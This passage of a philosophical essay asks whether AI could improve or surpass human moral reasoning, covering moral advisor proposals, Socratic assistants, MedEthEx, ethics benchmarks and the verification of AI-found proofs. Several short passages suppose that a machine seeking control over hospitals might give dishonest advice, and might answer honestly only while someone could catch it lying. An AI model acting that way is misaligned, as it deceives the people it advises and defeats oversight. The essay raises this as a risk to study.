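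Another part of Zhu and Lazar's study offers the closest thing to evidence that models can go beyond people. They compared each model's criteria with the experts'. Across 11 models and 100 cases, they counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's criteria and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts', even though they had picked cases in which the experts seemed to have the most to add. Some of this difference may just reflect longer lists, since models don't get tired. The count also doesn't show whether any of the extra points would change a philosopher's mind. Researchers could find out by showing the experts what they had missed and asking them to judge the cases again.

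## How AI might improve moral reasoning

A language model that lists considerations the experts missed could be useful even if it weighs them badly, because a person can do the weighing. Most proposals for improving moral reasoning with AI divide the work in a similar way. In the modest ones, the machine supplies facts or asks questions, and the person decides. In the most ambitious proposals, the machine does moral philosophy itself, and people either learn from it or follow its instructions.

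### Supplying facts and correcting bias

In 2015 Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a program for people who fall short of their own moral standards. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) explains that the user picks and ranks values from a list, and the program applies that ranking to the information it has and recommends what to do.

Giubilini and Savulescu develop this idea by describing an artificial moral advisor. They point out that we already use phone apps to find a restaurant that is near, cheap and good. The app gathers information, sorts it by our criteria and shows us the results. A diner who cares about animals only needs to add one criterion, such as no meat from intensive farms, and an American project has already made an app of that kind.

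Suppose Adam believes treatment is worth continuing if his father has at least an even chance of recognising people again. He dreads seeing Zack live on as a stranger, so he puts the chance at one in five. The advisor finds that three in five comparable patients recovered that far, and tells Adam that by his own standard the doctors should continue treatment. Giubilini and Savulescu would also like to connect the advisor to sensors that detect strong emotion or low blood sugar, so it could suggest postponing a difficult conversation.

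The idea goes back to the American philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say how an ideal observer would react to it, for example with approval. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them all at once. It has no personal stake, is not swayed by passions, is consistent, and is otherwise an ordinary person. Critics replied that no such person exists. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that a machine could help us come closer to that ideal.

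Firth's observer judges for everybody, while the advisor judges by its user's principles. If Firth's theory is correct, the observer's reaction would settle whether a son may put his father before three strangers. Adam and the strangers' families, however, could give the advisor the same facts and get opposite advice. Its designers made it this way because they want to respect each user's right to judge for himself, so it can solve problems that come from missing facts or poor reasoning, but not disagreements about principles.

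One worry is that the advisor might only make a selfish user more efficiently selfish. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of experts build in limits, such as a ban on advice to kill or steal. They accept that the advisor would then be unreliable in the rare cases where stealing is right, for instance to save someone from starving. Adam's case suggests that these limits would be hard to draw, because people disagree about whether switching off life support counts as killing. The experts would have to take a side or leave Adam without advice.

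Volkman and Gabriels (2023) argue in *AI Moral Enhancement* that any advisor of this type has one of two faults. If it only helps people act on their existing values, it doesn't make them much more moral. If it steers them towards better values, its designers must already know which values are better, and users who disagree can only obey it or ignore it.

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that an AI's moral advice will sometimes shock the person who receives it. A utilitarian might learn that her principles require her to give away half of her income. She could decide to give a third, or conclude that she was never really a utilitarian. Either way, she would be practising reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. So a machine with no principles of its own can still lead her to reconsider hers by showing her what they imply,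 and this might reduce some disagreements about principles.

Lara doubts that this would happen often. The program does all the reasoning that leads from the values to the advice, so users don't have to understand the connection and have little reason to rethink anything. He notes that Savulescu and Maslen recognised that their program might encourage deference more than deep reflection. A program could partly address this complaint by explaining its reasoning, but Adam could still ignore the explanation.

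Pim Haselager and Giulio Mecacci suggested in 2020 that humanity already knows a great deal about ethics and about its own moral weaknesses, and that AI could support us where we are weak, much as fitness apps support people who struggle to exercise. Writing on The Ethics Blog, Pär Segerdahl pictures a shopper looking to her phone for guidance among the vegetables and asks whether the app has made her wiser than Socrates. He fears that it would mostly make her pleased with herself. That is a fair reply to anyone who promises wisdom, but the app may still lead her to buy eggs from better-treated hens, which would benefit the hens even if she felt smug about it.

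Giubilini, Savulescu and three colleagues later identified another weakness in the early designs. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), they argue that a fixed list is a poor guide to people's values, because those values keep changing and people often don't know what they are. They propose, so far only in theory, a language model that learns about one user and helps her compare the person she wants to be with the choices she has made. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an advisor that combines several language models and likewise aims at reflective equilibrium.

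### Questioning the user

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose a machine that helps people reason without telling them what is right. The user starts with a tentative answer, and the machine questions it.

Suppose Adam says that a son never gives up on his father. The assistant might ask what counts as giving up, and why stopping the treatment would be worse than never visiting. It might ask how the doctors reached their ten-year prognosis. If Adam admitted that he would stop the treatment if Zack had asked him to, it would point out that "never" was too strong. It would explain what the main ethical theories imply about such cases, and warn him if he was too tired to think clearly. In Lara's later version, it would help him imagine how things look to the three people waiting for organs, without requiring him to feel sorry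 for them.

At the end Adam has his own view and has revised the parts he couldn't defend. Lara hopes that with practice people would reason better without the machine. He compares the assistant to a midwife, as Socrates compared himself, because it helps others produce ideas and has none of its own to teach. He admits that many users will not enjoy the experience.

Lara insists that the assistant must be neutral about moral values and hold users only to standards of good reasoning. But an argument he and Deckers make shows that it can't be completely neutral. They say that someone who sees no value in consistency is not making a logical error, because "good" doesn't mean "consistent". An assistant that presses Adam to be consistent is therefore relying on a value. This is only a minor problem for the proposal, because nearly everybody who wants help with a decision already values consistency.

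Volkman and Gabriels object, by contrast, that the assistant is too neutral. The real Socrates had opinions, and people learned by arguing with someone who held them. They suggest a collection of "AI mentors", each trained in one tradition, so that a user could argue with a virtual Confucius or Epictetus and watch the two argue with each other. They judge success as a philosophy teacher would, by how clearly and sensitively the student joins the discussion. Adam might hear one mentor on what sons owe their fathers and another on what anyone owes to strangers, and end up more confused. They accept this, since they think a philosopher's job is to make things harder. Their approach is good for a student, but Adam has to give the doctors an answer this week.

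In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) worries that chatbots may simply affirm what users think. People already ask chatbots for moral guidance, though nobody designed them for that purpose. Good friends and teachers don't approve of all our ideas, and Richter believes we need their resistance to develop our own judgement. He thinks that prompting users to reflect might help, but that researchers would have to test this.

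If the assistant did argue back, it would be best at exposing mistakes in reasoning. It could also show that some disagreements about principles are misunderstandings. Adam and his aunt might both say that loyalty comes first, then discover through the assistant's questions that she means loyalty to what Zack would have wanted and he means staying at the bedside. If they still disagreed after that, the assistant couldn't tell them who was right.

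### Finding principles in cases

In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to get a machine to discover how moral duties rank against each other. Their program used Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's well-known account of medical ethics, on which doctors should respect patients' autonomy, avoid harming them and do them good. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless another outweighs it. The account includes no rule for which duty wins when they conflict. As Anderson and colleagues explain in *MedEthEx*, the program learns this from cases and applies it to new ones.

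The cases all concern a patient who refuses treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because a relative once died after taking medicine and he now has an irrational fear of it. The program needs a score for each option on each duty, from plus 2 for fully satisfying it to minus 2 for seriously violating it. On that scale, the case might look like this:

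| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Difference | +4 | +4 | −2 |

Accepting his refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because he refused partly out of fear. If he had refused because of a lifelong religious conviction, accepting would score +2, and the difference would be -3.

Ethicists told the program the right answer for a few such cases. It then searched for conditions that were true whenever the ethicists had said to try again and false whenever they had said to accept. Its rule was that a doctor should try again if the difference for autonomy is at least -2 and the difference is either at least 1 for avoiding harm or at least 3 for doing good. This means a doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or would sacrifice a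 large benefit.

The frightened man meets these conditions, so the doctor should try again, but the religious man does not, because minus 3 is too low. If a patient who is afraid of needles refuses an injection that would make him feel slightly better, the doctor should accept his refusal, because doing so causes no harm and the difference for doing good is only 2. Two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit give 18 possible combinations, and the program found a rule for all of them from only four examples.

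The Andersons said that, as far as they knew, nobody had stated this principle before, although the ethicists' judgements implied it. At most, the exact wording was new. Philosophers had long defended a mild form of paternalism, which allows us to interfere with a dangerous choice if the person isn't choosing freely. In the 1980s, several writers on medical ethics argued that the more dangerous a refusal is, the more competent a patient must be for doctors to accept it. The program made this familiar idea precise. For example, it showed that the ethicists let even a small harm justify a second attempt, but a benefit had to be large to justify one.

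The program arguably discovered something, even though people supplied the duties, the scores and the verdicts. Linguists make a similar discovery when they work out rules of grammar that people follow but cannot state. Richter complains about a different kind of program, in which duties override good consequences only because the programmers decided they should. The Andersons avoided this by having their program learn the priorities, although it could learn only the ones their ethicists already had.

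This makes it hard to use the method on an unsolved problem. Nobody can tell the program the right answer in Adam's case, since people disagree about it. The program could learn a rule from similar cases on which people do agree and then extend it to Adam, but more than one rule may fit those cases. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes that a properly programmed machine may have just one duty, to secure a good enough level of expected welfare. In the Andersons' work on a care robot that must decide when to override an elderly patient's wishes, this single duty leads to the same verdict as their several duties. The two approaches may differ only in cases where we don't know which to believe.

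The method is therefore best at correcting inconsistent judgements and stating clearly what one group already thinks. It might be very useful to a hospital whose doctors treated similar refusals differently.

Later researchers applied the same principles with a different technique. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues trained a program on clinical cases using networks in which each consideration can strengthen or weaken others by degrees. They also report how difficult it was to turn principles like autonomy into something a computer can measure. With language models, people can now describe a case in ordinary words and get moral advice without scoring anything, but these models don't give a doctor a short rule to inspect.

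### Thinking further than people

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to surpass us in ethics because it would be better at reasoning and weighing evidence. His argument requires only that one moral view can be better reasoned than another, not that moral facts exist independently of human beings.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they were wiser, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. If you know it is in box B, you help Fred by giving him box B. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to help all of humanity in a similar way. It would predict what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be and had grown up closer together, and it would act only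 where those predicted wishes agreed.

If wiser versions of all of us agreed that a son may put his father first, the machine would give Adam that answer. If they disagreed, it would leave the question open. The proposal can therefore settle a disagreement about principles only if better thinking would remove it, and nobody knows how many such disagreements there are. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to share the correct moral view and also want to act on it. They look instead at bargains between people with different values. Such bargains might be an excellent way for people to live together, but they wouldn't show which of them was right.

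Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argued in 2026 that advanced AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them in advance. If so, it matters a great deal whether they extend our concepts to new cases in ways that we would accept on reflection. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, much like unsettled questions in science. If Claude comes to understand such questions better than people do, the company hopes it will use honest argument to help them understand better too. But it wants Claude's *behaviour* to stay close to norms that most people accept, and it tells Claude to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those norms as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

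This rule separates further thinking from acting on the result. It is a sensible precaution, because a clever argument for something monstrous is usually a bad one. But a machine that followed the rule in a society that accepted slavery might have discounted the argument for abolition. It could still have explained that argument to people, who could then have changed the norms.

Lara and Deckers give several reasons against going further and simply obeying a machine. Its designers would have to choose one moral theory, and moral progress would stop, just as a system built in the nineteenth century would have preserved that century's views about slavery and women. They also argue that a machine could not recognise a new moral fact. In their example, a man is about to boil some mussel-like animals he found on a beach when they say "cook me". He might be touched enough to change his mind, but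 a computer would rely on features that somebody had specified in advance. In 2019, Lara and Deckers knew of no computer that was at all sensitive to people's moral interests.

Lara and Deckers's point about progress is persuasive if the machine's views never change. Their argument about Geoff is less persuasive now, because it assumes that somebody must list the relevant features in advance. Language models now pick out morally relevant features of cases that nobody described to them in training, and a talking mussel would be an easy case. A model can notice that an animal has spoken and tell Geoff why that matters even if, as Lara and Deckers could still say, it isn't *touched* by hearing the animal speak.

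### Whether speed and consistency are improvements

Volkman and Gabriels question whether the speed and consistency that optimists often expect of machines would make them better than people at morality. A person who kills in self-defence breaks the rule against killing but doesn't deserve the same judgement as someone who kills for money. In 1955 Rosa Parks broke Alabama law by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and then refused to pay the fine. She was right both times, and her defiance contributed to major advances in civil rights. Volkman and Gabriels suggest that a machine that applied existing rules consistently could have hindered those advances, and that there might have been less progress without anger at injustice.

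These are good objections to following rules rigidly, but not to consistency, which means treating cases alike unless they differ in a relevant way. Self-defence is a relevant difference. If Alabama's officials believed that citizens were equal before the law, they were the ones being inconsistent, and a consistent machine might have exposed this. The point about anger is stronger, because a machine's proof that segregation was wrong would not have got anybody to refuse to give up a seat.

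Consistency can also lead to conclusions that people don't want to accept. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Most condemned it, and many kept that view even after failing to defend it. Volkman and Gabriels ask whether a morally competent machine should be just as unable to explain its judgements. A machine that discarded every judgement it couldn't support with a reason might lose some correct ones, but one that kept them all would be no improvement on us. Perhaps it should keep such judgements but have less confidence in them, as a careful person would.

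A machine that reads a thousand pages in a minute could use the time left before the doctors need an answer to consider more objections. Volkman and Gabriels observe that speed sometimes comes at the expense of accuracy. This is true of a hurried committee, but a machine doesn't have to stop early because it reads quickly.

Richter makes a more fundamental criticism, that designers have not worked out what moral competence is. He describes an experiment in which a robot had to fetch milk by the quickest route while crying babies lay along the way. It learned from human examples to stop and attend to them. The robot behaved well only because that behaviour was already in its data, and it had no way to examine the behaviour's purpose. Language models have a less visible version of this problem. Richter cites a 2026 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl in which newer versions of ChatGPT gave mostly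 utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. A user who didn't know this might mistake utilitarian advice for neutral advice.

Richter also says that designers can't copy human moral experts, because there is no agreed set of right answers to copy. He recommends that they study the skills involved in moral thinking, such as defining a concept like harm, finding counterexamples, and deciding which cases are alike. For example, if someone proposed saving money by refusing expensive treatment to the elderly, a competent judge would ask himself whether he would accept that rule if he didn't know his own age.

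These demands are reasonable, but they don't show that machines can't meet them. People have no agreed set of right answers either, yet a few have made moral progress by using the skills on Richter's list. He concludes that AI won't improve us morally *unless* its designers do this conceptual work first. He even thinks it seems possible for language models to take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

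### Knowing what is right without caring about it

We might naturally expect a very intelligent being to be good. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, argues that we can't rely on this, but mentions some evidence for it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism, in which case a superintelligence should see such wrongs even more clearly.

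Dung accepts that it might. He defends the orthogonality thesis, the view that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). Someone who wants his football team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side, because switching would make his team less likely to win. Similarly, a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips would usually have no reason to replace that goal with a moral one, even if it knew the moral goal was better and could adopt it, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

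One reply combines moral realism with the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. On this view, a machine that discovered the moral truth would have to care about it. Dung rejects this reply. Someone who knows they ought to visit their father but feels no inclination to go is at least an apparent counterexample.

Bostrom would not regard any of this as an objection. In the same paper where he expects superintelligence to surpass us in ethics, he warns that a superintelligence might turn the Earth into paperclip factories. Dung's argument is about what a machine would do with a correct answer, so it gives no reason to doubt that a machine could find one.

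A machine's goals affect whether it would give us the right answer to a moral question, because giving advice is an action and the machine would do it in whatever way served those goals. If one of those goals were more control over hospitals, it might give Adam and thousands of others excellent advice until a dishonest answer served that goal better. Yudkowsky's proposal is especially vulnerable to this, because the machine would be reporting what we would think if we were wiser, and we are not wise enough to check. An argument that Adam can follow himself is safer, although a machine much cleverer than he is might also be good at writing bad arguments that convince him.

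### The same concepts with different limits

The sceptic argues that a machine which shares our moral concepts will inherit our disagreements. The proposals above suggest that it would start with those disagreements but might not keep them. Two people can share a concept and still disagree because neither has had time to work out what their own judgements imply.

Suppose a philosopher has firm opinions about 200 cases and wants to know whether they are consistent. Checking all 19,900 pairs wouldn't be enough, because three judgements can conflict even when any two of them are compatible, as can happen with the principles behind the repugnant conclusion. There are 1,313,400 sets of three, which would take the philosopher about eleven years of full-time work to check at a minute each. A machine with the same concepts could do it much faster and without losing the early results.

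AI might also be more impartial than people, though this is less certain. A machine has no father in the hospital and needs no organs, so it has no stake in what happens to Zack. But it learned its concepts from people who do have such stakes, and it may have learned their partiality too. This matters most for our duties to future generations, who have written nothing for a machine to learn from. Engineers could have it argue from the position of each person affected, including people who don't exist yet, and report when its conclusion changes. People can do this too, but they tend to give up when the results go against them.

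All this would resolve some disagreements about principles but not others. Adam might think a father comes before three strangers and the strangers' families might disagree, even though each side's judgements are perfectly consistent. More checking wouldn't settle this. But a machine that thought further might find a reason that one side had overlooked and would accept, and the sceptic can't rule this out by pointing to the concepts both sides share.

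If Adam is in a moral dilemma in the strict sense, thinking further won't produce a right option. But a machine could still show him which of his commitments conflict and whether he could give one up.

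## How anyone could tell that a machine had solved a moral problem

Suppose a machine reported that it had settled whether a son may put his father before three strangers. Adam would want to know how anyone could tell. Mathematicians faced a similar question in 2026, when AI systems solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but they had a much better way to answer it than moral philosophers do.

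### How mathematicians check

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues them, to pick out important and difficult ones, and he chose 68. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 between them.

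Epoch AI had no answer key because nobody knew the answers in advance, so the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check. A checking program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement that Epoch AI supplied, relies only on permitted axioms, and contains no invalid step. This check requires no mathematical insight, but a person has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the problem mathematicians care about. Bloom did this for the statements that an AI had translated.

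On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by a model it had not released. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with Lean versions at 42 per cent and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. In late November more than half of the results still had no Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

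Even when a proof passes a computer's check, people may not know exactly what it proves. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Mathematicians accepted it because the Lean code ran without errors, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they could gain very little understanding from the 166-page paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the code and the paper do not match, although Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution.

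A similar dispute arose over Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory rests on firm mathematical foundations, which is part of another famous problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the Lean code matched the problem and said they were satisfied. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the proof that the computer checked is valid but doesn't solve that part of the problem.

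On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. It has passed the strictest kind of check: independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced the stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day, but nobody outside the team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In early December OpenAI also claimed to have refuted a well-known conjecture about four-dimensional shapes, but IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* found no independent mathematician who had publicly confirmed it.

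### What could stand in for a proof

Some results in ethics are proofs. A computer could check Arrhenius's impossibility theorem in population ethics like any other mathematics, but the check wouldn't show which of his conditions to give up. Mathematicians also have to choose their axioms, but they agree on nearly all the ones they use, while moral philosophers have no similar agreement about theirs.

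A sceptic could also point to the Yang–Mills dispute. If experts can disagree about whether a formal statement captures a question in mathematical physics, it will be much harder to capture "Would I be betraying my father?" Someone asking that question therefore has good reason to want an answer in ordinary language, but it doesn't follow that he couldn't check the answer.

Counterexamples are the closest thing ethics has to a quick check. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of Bloom's conjectures by finding a case in which it fails. Similarly, someone who says that we should always save the most lives has to deal with the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. It might take a philosopher years to think of such a case, but anyone can understand it in a minute. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and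 no mathematician could go on believing it if somebody found an exception. But a determined defender of the moral principle can reply that the surgeon *should* kill the visitor.

A moral counterexample makes a principle harder to believe but doesn't strictly refute it. A machine that found twenty good counterexamples might persuade nearly everyone to abandon the principle, and anyone who still held it would at least know what else it required them to accept.

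### Whether a benchmark for ethics is possible

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody could build a benchmark that measures whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark is a set of test data and a way to score a model's performance on it. Developers use benchmarks to compare models at tasks such as translation, and some have tried to benchmark morality by asking which option a model picks in a moral dilemma.

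LaCroix and Luccioni think this misuses the dilemmas. In one famous example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would act in both cases, a Kantian would refuse to push the man, and most people say they would divert the trolley but not push. Philosophers use these cases to bring out tensions between theories and intuitions, not to test whether someone knows the right answer, so a developer who marks one option as correct has taken a side.

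LaCroix and Luccioni object more generally that a benchmark for ethics assumes moral realism, because its scores measure correctness only if there are correct answers to compare with. Developers usually haven't argued for realism, so they are assuming what they need to show. LaCroix and Luccioni add that the variety of real situations would make a benchmark impossible even if they were wrong about the nature of ethics. They recommend talking about AI's *values*, which are always somebody's, so that developers have to say whose values they mean.

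Real situations vary so much that a high score on a set of dilemmas doesn't show that a model is ethical. But a benchmark of clear cases could still reveal bad systems. A model that recommends torturing a child for fun, for example, has failed by the standards of every moral theory that anyone takes seriously, and a developer doesn't have to be a moral realist to say so.

A benchmark doesn't always need an answer key. Bloom's 68 problems had none, and the test worked because there was a reliable way to check the models' answers. In MoReBench, which grades moral reasoning, experts' arguments for opposite conclusions earned almost the same score. Its scoring depends on some reasoning being better than other reasoning, but not on each dilemma having a correct verdict. Ethics lacks a checker as reliable as Lean, and without one, no benchmark could show that a machine had solved a moral problem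 on which people still disagree.

Talking about values doesn't remove this difficulty. An advisor could be perfectly aligned with the values of a Jamaican planter in 1800, and we would still want to say that its advice about slavery was wrong.

### If we can check an answer, could we have found it?

A sceptic can argue that nobody could ever tell that a machine had solved a moral problem that humans cannot. If we are persuaded by reasons we accept, we already had everything we needed to find the machine's answer ourselves, so it has not solved a problem that we couldn't. If we are not persuaded, we have no grounds to accept the answer.

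Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, so being able to check a machine's answer doesn't show that we could have found it ourselves. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 may take you several minutes, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, you can check them in a few seconds. The gap was much larger for the Riemann hypothesis. Computers could have verified a proof years ago if anyone had had one to give them.

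When people care whether a machine can help them solve a moral problem, they care whether they would find the answer themselves in their lifetimes. In principle, they could find any argument they can understand, because a person with unlimited time could write out every possible page of text and eventually reach the one that solves Adam's problem. But people who would die before reaching that page have not solved the problem, even if they could understand every step of the solution.

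Short moral arguments can also remain undiscovered for a long time. In 1972 Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He then asked why distance should matter when a similar sacrifice could save a child abroad. Many people reject his conclusion, but nobody needs special training to understand the argument, and people had known about drowning and distant famines for thousands of years.

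Length weakens an argument much more in ethics than in mathematics. Every step in a Lean proof is certain, given the axioms, so a proof with 17 million lines can be as secure as one with ten. A step in a moral argument is usually only plausible. Suppose Adam is 95 per cent confident of each step, the steps are independent, and the argument needs them all. With ten steps, he should be about 60 per cent confident that the whole argument works, and with fifty, only about 8 per cent. To convince him, a machine should therefore look for short arguments, or for several that reach the same conclusion from different starting points.

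Adam can also make mistakes when he checks an argument. He could ask another machine to attack each step, because he may recognise a flaw more easily once the machine has pointed it out. That would help only if the second machine really tried to find the flaws.

### When the answer is abhorrent

The other half of the dilemma is more plausible. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery", in which the state would choose healthy people at random, kill them, and use their organs to save a larger number of patients. Most people find it abhorrent. A machine might recommend such a lottery and add that no human could follow the reasons.

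We would have some grounds to accept this, contrary to what the sceptic says. Suppose that Adam gives the lottery one chance in a thousand of being right, and that the machine judges 99 out of 100 moral questions correctly. Consider 100,000 proposals that seem as bad to him as the lottery. If his estimate is accurate, 100 of them are right, and the machine will endorse 99 of those. The other 99,900 are wrong, and the machine will endorse 999 of those. A proposal that the machine endorses therefore has a 99 in 1,098 chance of being right, or about 9 per cent, up from 0.1 per cent.

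That is ninety times his original estimate, so the machine's verdict gives him a reason to think again, but it doesn't come close to justifying the killing of innocent people. He would be right to refuse, even though we are assuming the machine is a far better judge than any human we know of.

It is also hard to see how he could learn that the machine is right 99 times out of 100. He can count a moral verdict as a success only if he can judge it independently, which usually means that people eventually saw the reasons for it. The machine's record would therefore come from questions that humans can check, and it might do worse on the rest. A machine that didn't care about morality, which Dung thinks is possible, might also answer honestly only while someone could catch it lying.

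So the machine's record gives Adam some reason to accept an answer he can't understand, but probably not enough to act on if the answer is abhorrent. A less alarming recommendation needs less support. If the machine told him to visit an elderly neighbour for reasons he couldn't understand, he would have little reason not to go.

Abhorrence can also mislead us. Many white Americans in the 1950s felt sincere disgust at marriages between black and white people. We trust our horror at the survival lottery more, partly because it doesn't depend on contempt for any group and partly because it remains when we think carefully about what the lottery would involve. A machine could test this by describing the patients who die under the present system as vividly as the people whom the lottery would kill. Some of our horror might then fade. If all of it did, we would have our own reasons to reconsider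 and would no longer be relying on the machine's word.

### What "solved" would mean

Philosophers disagree about what moral claims are, and this affects what would count as solving a moral problem.

Moral realism makes the sceptical argument harder to defend, because a non-human mind might be able to discover truths that don't depend on human opinion. It also makes a machine's success harder to recognise, because everyone could be wrong about the right answer. A sceptic could still accept McDowell's form of realism, in which moral features of a situation are really there but only people with the right sensibility can see them. The sceptic could then deny that a machine could ever acquire this sensibility.

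Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever the right reasoning procedure would lead to. On one version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To solve Adam's problem, someone would have to work out whether he, Zack or any of the patients waiting for organs could reasonably reject a principle that lets sons favour their fathers. A machine might be very good at this, because it could consider each person's objections without tiring or taking sides. On a Kantian version, the procedure depends only on reason, so it isn't specific to humans. Other constructivists start from what human beings value, which gives the sceptic more support. Even so, a machine could work out what follows from our values without sharing them.

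According to relativism, an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, such as the code of a particular society. A machine could solve many moral problems by showing what a framework implies. But if Adam and the strangers' families have different frameworks, there may be nothing left to solve once the machine has described both. The sceptic's conclusion would then be true, but the reason would not be specific to machines, since no human could settle the disagreement either.

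Expressivism seems to help the sceptic most, but it still allows a machine to help solve a moral problem. Expressivists think that when Adam calls it wrong to stop the treatment, he is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. A machine without attitudes therefore couldn't hold a moral view, and could say "that's wrong" only as an actor does. But it might still change Adam's attitudes by telling him something he didn't know or showing him that two of them conflict. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn also think it makes sense to talk about moral mistakes and improvements. If Adam and the families came to share an attitude that survived full information and hard questioning, an expressivist could call the problem solved, even if a machine had supplied most of the information and questions.

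None of these views fully supports the sceptic. An expressivist can deny that the machine made a moral judgement, but not that it produced the argument that ended the disagreement. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that a test of moral correctness depends on a view of what correctness is. A constructivist could design such a test as well as a realist could, but she would first have to defend her procedure.

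### Fitting principles and cases together

Most philosophers check moral claims by something like reflective equilibrium, a method named by the American philosopher John Rawls. It has no fixed axioms, so if a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, either might have to change.

Suppose Adam begins with the principle that he should save as many lives as possible. He remembers the surgeon who could kill a visitor to save five patients and can't accept the killing, so he changes the principle to "save as many as possible without killing anyone". He then has to decide whether stopping Zack's treatment would count as killing. He thinks of a dying woman who asks her doctors to switch off her ventilator, and he doesn't believe that doctors who do so have murdered her. Zack made no such request, so Adam might conclude that what matters is whether the patient would have agreed.

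A machine's proposal passes this test if it fits what Adam believes after reflection better than the alternatives do, and still fits when he tries it on new cases. Most experiments on AI advice have measured whether people like the advice, which is a much less demanding test.

The limitation is that careful people can reach different conclusions. Imagine that Adam talks to the daughter of a woman who needs a liver. Both begin by believing that people owe their parents something special and that every life matters equally. When these beliefs conflict, Adam decides that only public officials have to count every life equally. The daughter decides that family loyalty covers visits and birthday presents, but not matters of life and death. They each test their views on hundreds of cases and revise them where necessary. Both resolve the conflict between their beliefs, but they still disagree about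 Zack.

If realism is true, at least one of them is wrong, but reflective equilibrium can't identify which. A constructivist might say that both answers are acceptable, or that the two must continue until they find a principle they can share. A machine could look for a case that would unsettle one of them, though there might not be one. Reflective equilibrium can therefore show that an answer is good for someone who starts where Adam does, but people usually mean more than that when they say a problem has been solved.

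A fully consistent view can also be terrible. In the 1850s the Virginian lawyer George Fitzhugh noticed that it was awkward to defend slavery for black people while praising freedom for white ones. He removed the inconsistency by arguing that slavery would be good for white labourers too.

### How people settled the question of slavery

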